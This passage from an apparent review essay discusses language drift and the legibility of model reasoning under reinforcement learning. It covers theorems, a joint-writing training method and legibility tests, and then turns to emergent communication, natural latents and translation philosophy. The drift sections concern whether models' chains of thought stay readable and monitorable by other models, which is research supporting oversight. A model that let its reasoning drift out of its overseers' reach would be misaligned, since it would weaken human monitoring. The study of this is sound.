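| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers on the questions with the least legible reasoning in Jose's run | 78% | 48% |

The second provider's version of R1 wrote readable text and gave better answers, so the first provider had probably set the model up badly. In a reply, Jose called the rerun convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims. Jose still thinks illegible text can help a model, even if readable text would help more. When Jose sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility correlated very little with correctness overall. The rerun did not repeat the removal test, so that question remains open.

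*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes limitations of using language models to judge illegible reasoning, and reports trouble reproducing such reasoning in open models. The clearest examples therefore come from OpenAI's models, whose full reasoning few outsiders can read.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about drift, which they measure by KL divergence. For a question x, let P(z, y | x) be the probability that a person would write the reasoning z and the answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the same probability for the model. The drift is then

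LD(π) = average over x of KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x)).

A model therefore drifts when it gives low probability to things that people write.

The first theorem is that rewarding only the final answer puts no limit on drift. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller pair each correct answer with the reasoning that people are least likely to write, then shift more and more of the model's probability to these pairs. This makes drift grow without limit and never lowers the reward.

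The second theorem states that supervised training on a fixed collection of texts does set a limit on drift. It holds because such training must not make the model worse at predicting the collection, so the model cannot give vanishingly low probability to the texts in it. The proof assumes that the source of those texts gives at least a small probability to anything a person might write. The limit may be very high, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

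According to the third theorem, a looser limit on drift always allows a higher maximum reward. The proof starts with the best model within a limit and mixes in a little of a model that always answers correctly. This raises the reward, so the mixed model must lie outside the limit, or the original model would not have been the best within it.

### Whether readable reasoning must cost reward

The drift in the third theorem can lie wholly in the answers, and a small example shows how much this matters. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60 percent of the time, whatever reasoning they write. A model writes exactly the same mix of reasoning as people do, but then gives the correct answer with probability q. Its drift is

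0.6 log(0.6 / q) + 0.4 log(0.4 / (1 − q)).

This is 0.31 nats when q is 0.9, 1.18 nats when q is 0.99 and 2.09 nats when q is 0.999. Drift rises with reward, as the theorem requires, but the reasoning stays as readable as it was at the start.

Sullivan and Koller argue that this is still language drift, because people's reasoning about very hard problems mostly leads to wrong answers. If a model wrote such reasoning and then gave correct answers, it would have to mean something different by it. This is a fair point about a model that copies people's mistakes. A better model could write correct reasoning in plain English that people can follow but seldom think of themselves. Sullivan and Koller's definition counts this as drift too, because the model is less likely to write the mistakes people usually make.

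Under this definition, a model can also write a lot of nonsense and still have low drift. A model that wrote like a person half the time and produced gibberish the other half would have a drift of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is less than the drift of the readable model that is right 99 percent of the time. A limit on drift therefore does not ensure readable text, and the third theorem does not prove that reasoning must become unreadable as reward rises.

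In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested a way to keep reasoning readable without giving up reward. They trained a model on competition mathematics while a frozen copy of its original version helped to write each solution. A coin flip decided which of the two wrote each new word. The reward depended on their joint answer, so the trained model did better if the frozen copy could continue from what it had written.

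The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts. In the second column of figures, the trained model and its earlier version took turns writing steps. The last column shows how poorly the earlier version predicted the trained model's reasoning.

| Training | Alone | Taking turns | Surprise per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
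| The same, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
| With a weak KL penalty | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 |
| With a strong KL penalty | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Writing jointly with the old self | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

Joint writing made the reasoning about 9 percent less surprising with no clear loss of accuracy, given standard errors of about two points. The strong KL penalty made it slightly less surprising still but lowered accuracy by more than five points. How much reward is lost by making the reasoning more readable therefore depends on the method. Ordinary training also added headings and bold labels, while joint writing added phrases that link one step to the next.

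These results don't rule out a trade-off on harder problems. Jiao and colleagues cite analyses that trace part of the gains from reinforcement learning to the tokens where the trained model differs most from the original. They also point out that success when the two models take turns doesn't prove that the original model understands the trained one's reasoning, because it may correct errors or solve parts of the problem on its own.

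### Guessing the answer from part of the reasoning

Nobody can calculate drift as Sullivan and Koller define it, because that would require knowing the probability of everything a person might write. In their experiments, they instead measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. Their four-step design draws on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026).

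1. Train a small model on grade-school word problems, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised training on written solutions.
2. Have it solve new problems, and save its reasoning and answers.
3. Cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0 to 90 percent of its length.
4. Show each part to three other small models without the question, and have them guess the answer that the first model gave, whether or not it was correct.

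The reasoning is legible to the other models if they can guess the answer early. Sullivan and Koller trained three models with five random seeds (random settings that differ between runs) for each method. They also tested whether runs from different seeds could follow each other's reasoning. A negative number in the table means the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

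| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to other seeds | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The written reasoning of Llama and Gemma became less legible during reinforcement learning, but Qwen's did not. Before this training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems but kept writing after its answer, so about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve hardly any of the problems at first. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour. That is plausible, but Qwen was the only model that started with much skill, and it also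 differs from Llama and Gemma in other ways.

Llama and Gemma runs from different seeds also followed each other's reasoning less well after reinforcement learning, which suggests that each run drifted differently. If so, a model with the same training may be no better at monitoring another's reasoning. However, the supervised runs had all learned from the same written solutions, which would make their reasoning easier for each other to follow.

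The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the legibility figures are areas under a curve. Each of the ten cuts probably counts as one unit, which would make Llama's −0.24 an average difference of only about three percentage points. The test may also measure familiarity, because supervised training taught the models to write like the published solutions, and the models that did the guessing may have seen similar text.

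The models seem to use the reasoning they write. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with its reasoning about another problem, the probability of its original answer fell in every run. In one published example, Gemma had to work out how many friends Lily and Amy have together if Lily has 50 and Amy has 20 more. After reinforcement learning, it wrote that Lily has "50 + 50 = 100 friends", then added 20 and gave the correct total of 120. The 100 makes sense as Lily's 50 friends plus the same number for Amy, but Gemma attributed them all to Lily.

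A person could probably work out what Gemma meant, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models' reasoning is much easier to follow than the strangest passages from frontier models. The readers in their test were all small language models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. People might find some of the reasoning easier or harder to understand than these models did.

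## What a translation shows about the agents' categories

Inferring agents' categories from how well their symbols translate depends on premises that experiments often leave untested. A symbol that translates well as "bird on a branch" may suggest that the agents have picked out the same thing in the world as people have, while a symbol nobody can translate may suggest that they divide the world in some alien way. Both conclusions bear on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

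### From a good translation to a shared category

Written out in full, the argument from a good translation runs as follows.

1. The phrase applies in the same situations as the message, including situations outside the test.
2. The content of the phrase comes from the message and not from the translator.
3. The receiver takes the message in the same way as the sender uses it.
4. The agents found the category themselves, without getting it from human labels or from the design of the experiment.
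5. Therefore, the agents have independently arrived at a category that people use.

Agents that learned a category from human labels share it with people, but this is not evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns the categories that learners find on their own.

A phrase can easily match a message by luck when the test is small. Suppose a test has only four situations. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them into those where the agents send the message and those where they don't. If a translator has 50 phrases and each applies to a random subset of the situations, the chance that at least one matches the message perfectly is 96 percent, whatever the message means. With ten situations the chance is about 5 percent, and with twenty it is about 1 in 20,000.

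Testing more situations doesn't help if the same properties always occur together, as birds and branches might. The test has to include birds on the ground and branches without birds.

The translator can also supply the content of a translation. Andreas and colleagues searched a list that held only phrases for birds, and a translator trained on captions added a computer mouse to its translation. In both cases, the output would look like a human category even if the agents had contributed nothing.

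In most of the early work, the agents did not find the categories themselves. Dessì and colleagues point out that the well-known games with natural photographs, including those of Lazaridou and colleagues and of Havrylov and Titov, all used vision networks trained on human labels. Dessì and colleagues' own agents had no labels to learn from. They also could not infer the number of classes from the size of their vocabulary, which had 2,048 symbols, more than twice the number of classes in the photographs.

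Dessì and colleagues then froze the sender's vision network and trained a linear classifier on its output to name the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classifier was right 59.0 percent of the time when the agents had trained on altered views with separate vision networks, but less than 5 percent of the time when they had trained on identical views. The same test gave 60.6 percent on SimCLR's output and 76.5 percent on the output of a network trained with labels. A game without labels can therefore produce a network from which human classes are fairly easy to recover. This doesn't show that the agents use those classes, since the classifier learned them from labels.

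Some human choices remain even without the labels. The researchers decided how to alter the views. The people who built ImageNet chose its categories and collected photographs for each, so the agents learned from images selected to fit human categories.

### Coordination without shared meaning

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, built a game in which success doesn't guarantee that the receiver understands the sender. The sender sees whether its environment is red or green and sends a signal. The receiver, in a separate room, opens or closes a switch. Both get the same reward, but the sender never sees the action and the receiver never sees the colour. The agents take turns in the two roles, and nobody tells them which action goes with which colour.

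Each agent keeps a running total of the reward that every signal has earned, with one total for each colour it saw as sender and one for each action it took as receiver. It then favours whatever has paid off. Suppose that the right actions are to open the switch for red and close it for green. Two agents can settle on this arrangement:

| | Sends signal 1 for | On receiving signal 1 |
|---|---|---|
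| Agent A | red | closes the switch |
| Agent B | green | opens the switch |

When A sees red and sends signal 1, B correctly opens the switch. When B sees green and sends signal 1, A correctly closes it. Each agent uses signal 2 for the other colour, so the pair never fails. Yet if A had received its own signal 1 for red, it would have closed the switch. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding, and say the sender's intent is met only if the sender would have taken the same action as the receiver.

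They ran each experiment 1,000 times. The agents played 10,000 rounds. Then either a newcomer joined or two agents that had never played together began to do so, and play continued for another 10,000 rounds. The highest possible reward is 1.

| First phase | Reward | Sender's intent met | Change | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all pairs play | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth joins | 0.99 |
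| Three agents, one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | That pair may play | 0.71 |

In about 40 percent of runs with two agents, the sender's intent was almost always met, and in another 40 percent it was almost never met. The reward was perfect in both groups, so it did not show which runs had gone wrong.

Three agents that all play each other avoid the problem. Agent C reacts to signal 1 in the same way whether A or B sent it, so C can succeed with both only if they send it for the same colour. The same is true when A or B is the listener, so all three must use the signals alike. This argument doesn't hold if two of the agents never play each other. Adding a fourth agent didn't help when the four were split into two groups and each agent played only with members of the other group.

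The experiment's design may partly explain the newcomer's trouble. The agents' random exploration fell to zero over the first 5,000 rounds, so by the time the third agent arrived, the original pair had stopped trying alternatives and had been rewarded for their habits for thousands of rounds. Agents that kept exploring might have repaired the misunderstanding. The separate rooms are also an extreme case. Kondylidis and colleagues chose them to represent agents that perceive the world very differently, as people and machines may.

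If a translator pools the messages from such a pair, signal 1 occurs equally often with red and with green, so it appears to mean nothing, although the agents coordinate perfectly. If the translator learns only from A, it will translate signal 1 as "red", and anyone relying on that translation will misread B every time. Andreas and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that both players follow the same policy. When one agent only sends and the other only receives, researchers have to check signalling and listening separately.

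Agents that really agree with each other may still not agree with people. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiments, senders and receivers came to represent images in almost the same way, but their representations moved away from the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni compare this to a "conceptual pact", the private understanding that two people can develop in conversation.

### From a failed translation to alien categories

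The argument from failure needs its own premises.

1. The translator would have found a good phrase if one existed.
2. The task gave the agents a reason to mark the distinctions that people make.
3. If people had the category, they would have a phrase for it.
4. Therefore, the agents' categories are not human ones.

The most ordinary explanation for a failed translation is a weak translator. The method that Levy and colleagues used scored lower on Chinese captions than on any of the trained protocols, but this is not evidence that Chinese speakers have alien categories. Researchers could test the translator on a code whose meaning is known. They could make one by replacing the words in human descriptions with arbitrary symbols and cutting the messages to the same length as the agents' messages, then measure how much the translator recovers. A failure on the agents' protocol is evidence about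 their categories only if the translator succeeds on the known code.

The task may also never have rewarded the distinction that humans make. Agents that only have to pick a dog out from cars and chairs have no reason to send different symbols for dogs and cats. Levy and colleagues found that messages were easier to translate when the game involved a greater variety of subjects. Harder games with little variety led to what they call pragmatic messages, which are hard to interpret. The photographs came from the same collection each time, so a difference in translatability between these protocols is better evidence about the distractors than about what the agents can represent.

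People can recognise some categories that they have no phrase for. One symbol that Dessì and colleagues examined, for example, seemed to cover man-made objects with simple flat shapes. A better test than asking people to name the category is to show them twenty pictures that trigger the symbol and ask them to sort new ones. If they sort the new pictures as the sender does, they have grasped the category.

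### What natural latents guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell argue that some convergence of concepts must already exist. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding things to name before they hear the words. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a theorem that gives conditions under which two learners are guaranteed to converge in this way. Suppose an agent and a person make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each learner's variable Λ must account for everything the observations share, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). This condition is called mediation. The agent's variable must also be readable from either observation alone, a condition called redundancy. A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

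The person's variable then determines the agent's, because the agent's variable can be read from each observation, so it is information the two observations share, and the person's variable accounts for everything they share.

No weaker condition gives the same guarantee. The person could use X₁ itself as the explanatory variable, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. For the guarantee to hold in that case, the agent's variable must be readable from X₁. The person could also use X₂, so the agent's variable must be readable from X₂ as well.

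The guarantee still holds approximately when there are small errors. If the redundancy error is ε_red and the mediation error is ε_med, the person's variable determines the agent's to within ε_med + 2ε_red. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Someone who thinks in terms of the coin's bias can therefore work out the more common side to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a complete guess between two sides.

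Referential games meet few of these conditions. Their agents usually make no predictions about photographs, so there is nothing to compare with a person's predictions. An exception is the listener that Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky built, which predicts what it will observe later.

In the game with identical photographs, X₁ and X₂ are the same photograph, so a variable that accounts for everything they share must contain the whole photograph. That variable is the natural latent, and no symbol from a vocabulary of 100 can convey it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that agents playing this game will develop symbols for objects.

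If the sender gives the same symbol to two versions of a picture that are cropped and coloured differently, the symbol satisfies redundancy, at least approximately. Researchers could measure how closely it does so by counting how often the symbol stays the same. Anyone whose description captured everything the two versions share could then work out the symbol.

However, "work out" may mean something very complicated. Suppose a sender assigned photographs to 2,048 piles at random, but always recognised a cropped photograph and put it in the same pile as the original. Its symbols would satisfy redundancy perfectly, and a complete description of a photograph would determine its pile. But the only way to describe a pile would be to list its contents. The theorem guarantees that the information is available, but not that the translation will be short.

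Natural latents also don't always exist, even approximately. Where they do, Wentworth and Lorell expect a learner to find them if it has to predict some observations from others through a narrow channel. They present this as an intuition, without proof. A referential game provides the narrow channel but rewards identifying the target rather than predicting observations, which is probably why its protocols are a poor place to look for natural latents.

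### What Quine and Davidson would conclude

Wentworth and Lorell take their problem from Quine, who argued that theories with different internal structures can make the same predictions. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how Quine applied a related idea to translation. He imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language by watching people speak. When a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But an undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so a second linguist who writes down "undetached rabbit part" will have exactly the same evidence.

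A linguist could try to decide whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part" by pointing at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied that the linguist also has to translate "is the same as", which might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a "yes" would fit both translations. Philosophers still disagree about whether such replies always work. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed versions of the objection to Quine, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended him.

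Quine held that even all the physical facts together don't settle which translation is right, so there is no fact of the matter for translators to be uncertain about. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles any scientific theory, yet nobody concludes that tables don't exist. Quine replied that once scientists adopt a theory of nature, it fixes the facts about tables but still allows rival translations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high.

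The rabbit problem restricts what a translation of an emergent protocol can show about the agents' categories. Belief matching would score "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" identically, because they apply in the same situations. Natural latents don't separate them either, since each determines the other. A good translation can therefore support the claim that the agents distinguish scenes with rabbits from scenes without them, but it can't show that they treat a rabbit as one whole thing.

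In a passage reprinted in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), a course handout, Quine writes that translation is a matter of "better and worse manuals rather than flatly right and wrong ones". A partial translation of a protocol would be a fairly good manual if it helped people predict and work with the agents. Quine would not treat the untranslated remainder as evidence of alien concepts, because he holds that to call a language radically different from ours is "to say no more than that the translations do not come smoothly".

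Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, quotes that remark and goes further. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) gives a two-part argument against the idea that speakers of different languages might organise the world in ways that can't be compared.

Davidson first considers languages that cannot be translated at all. An alternative conceptual scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He argues that people cannot understand what it is for sentences in another language to be true except by translating them into a language they know, so nobody could recognise such a scheme.

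The second part of Davidson's argument concerns partial failure of translation. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl. The friend may have mistaken the boat, or may use the word "yawl" differently. A listener has to choose between explanations like these, and can only begin by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson calls this assumption charity and holds that it "is not an option" but a condition of interpreting anyone. Local failures and disagreements make sense only against a background of successful translation. Davidson concludes that people can't intelligibly say either that conceptual schemes differ or that everyone shares one.

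Davidson would treat the part that translates as shared background and describe the rest as local differences. He allows that one language may have a simple word with no counterpart in another. An agent's symbol for birds on branches would look like such a word.

Researchers who score a translation must also decide whether a mismatch with human categories is an error or a difference in the agent's categories. If a sender uses one symbol for 70 dogs and 30 wolves, a researcher can translate it as "dog" and count 30 mistakes, or as "dog or wolf" and count none. A purity score automatically counts the wolves as mistakes. Testing the sender on new cases can help researchers decide. If it uses the symbol for every wolf it sees, calling those uses mistakes does not explain why they are so consistent.

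Davidson's case against untranslatable languages applies less well to artificial agents. It depends on a close link between language and beliefs, and it is doubtful that a sender with 100 symbols has beliefs in Davidson's sense. The games also provide evidence of communication without translation, since a receiver that finds the target from the message alone must have received information. Davidson could answer that this is signalling and not language, but then his argument doesn't rule out untranslatable signals, which are what researchers want to know about. The argument is disputed even for human languages. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples, and argues that the step from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative schemes" depends on an equivocation.

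Davidson's account of interpretation also shows a risk in using translation to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), the method itself "enforces" the conclusion that the speaker's beliefs are largely true and largely like the interpreter's own. A translator built on the assumption that messages read like captions is charitable in the same way. If a method would find agreement whatever the agents were doing, that agreement is no evidence that they share human categories.

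### A test that could count against the hypothesis

A useful test would have to be one that the translation could fail for the right reason. It might go as follows.

1. *Build a rich world.* Film or simulate scenes in which many objects move, hide one another and change, without sorting the scenes by category. Break up the usual coincidences, so that birds also appear indoors and pale areas also appear where there is no snow.
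2. *Train without human labels.* The agents learn to see from scratch, without captions, class names or a language model. Each population has at least three agents, and every agent plays both roles with every other.
3. *Use several tasks.* The same agents have to find targets, predict what will happen next, fetch things and warn each other about obstacles, all through one narrow channel. A shallow trick such as comparing brightness might win one of these games but is unlikely to win them all.
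4. *Fix the translator in advance.* Before seeing any messages, the researchers choose the pool of phrases, the maximum length and the rule for selecting a translation. They confirm that the translator can recover a planted code with known meanings. They then produce the dictionary from one set of scenes and don't change it.
5. *Predict behaviour in new scenes.* People who have never seen the protocol read a phrase and predict whether the sender will use that message for a new scene, and what a receiver will do on getting it. The scenes should be ones where the phrase and its closest rivals lead to different predictions.

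People's predictions need a lower and an upper limit for comparison. The lower limit is how well people predict when the phrases are shuffled among the messages. The upper limit is how well a network predicts after training on records of the agents' play, with no human concepts in its input. A second group of people should see example scenes for each message instead of a phrase.

Suppose people are right 50 percent of the time with shuffled phrases, and the network is right 90 percent of the time. If people reach 85 percent with the real phrases, the translation captures 35 of the 40 points between those two scores, and the agents' categories are close to human ones. If people reach only 60 percent with phrases but 85 percent with examples, they recognise the categories but lack words for them. If they reach 60 percent with both, three quarters of the agents' predictable behaviour depends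 on distinctions that people neither name nor pick up from examples.

That last result would count against the hypothesis if it held across tasks and populations, and if the gap did not shrink as the world became richer. Comparing the populations with each other would then show which part of the hypothesis had failed. If separately trained populations shared categories that differed from people's, learners would be converging, but not on human concepts. If each population had its own categories, the claim that learners converge at all would also be in doubt.

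Supporters of the hypothesis could still object afterwards that the tasks were too narrow or the world too simple. Before anyone trains the agents, supporters and critics would therefore have to agree on the world, the tasks and the size of gap that counts as failure.
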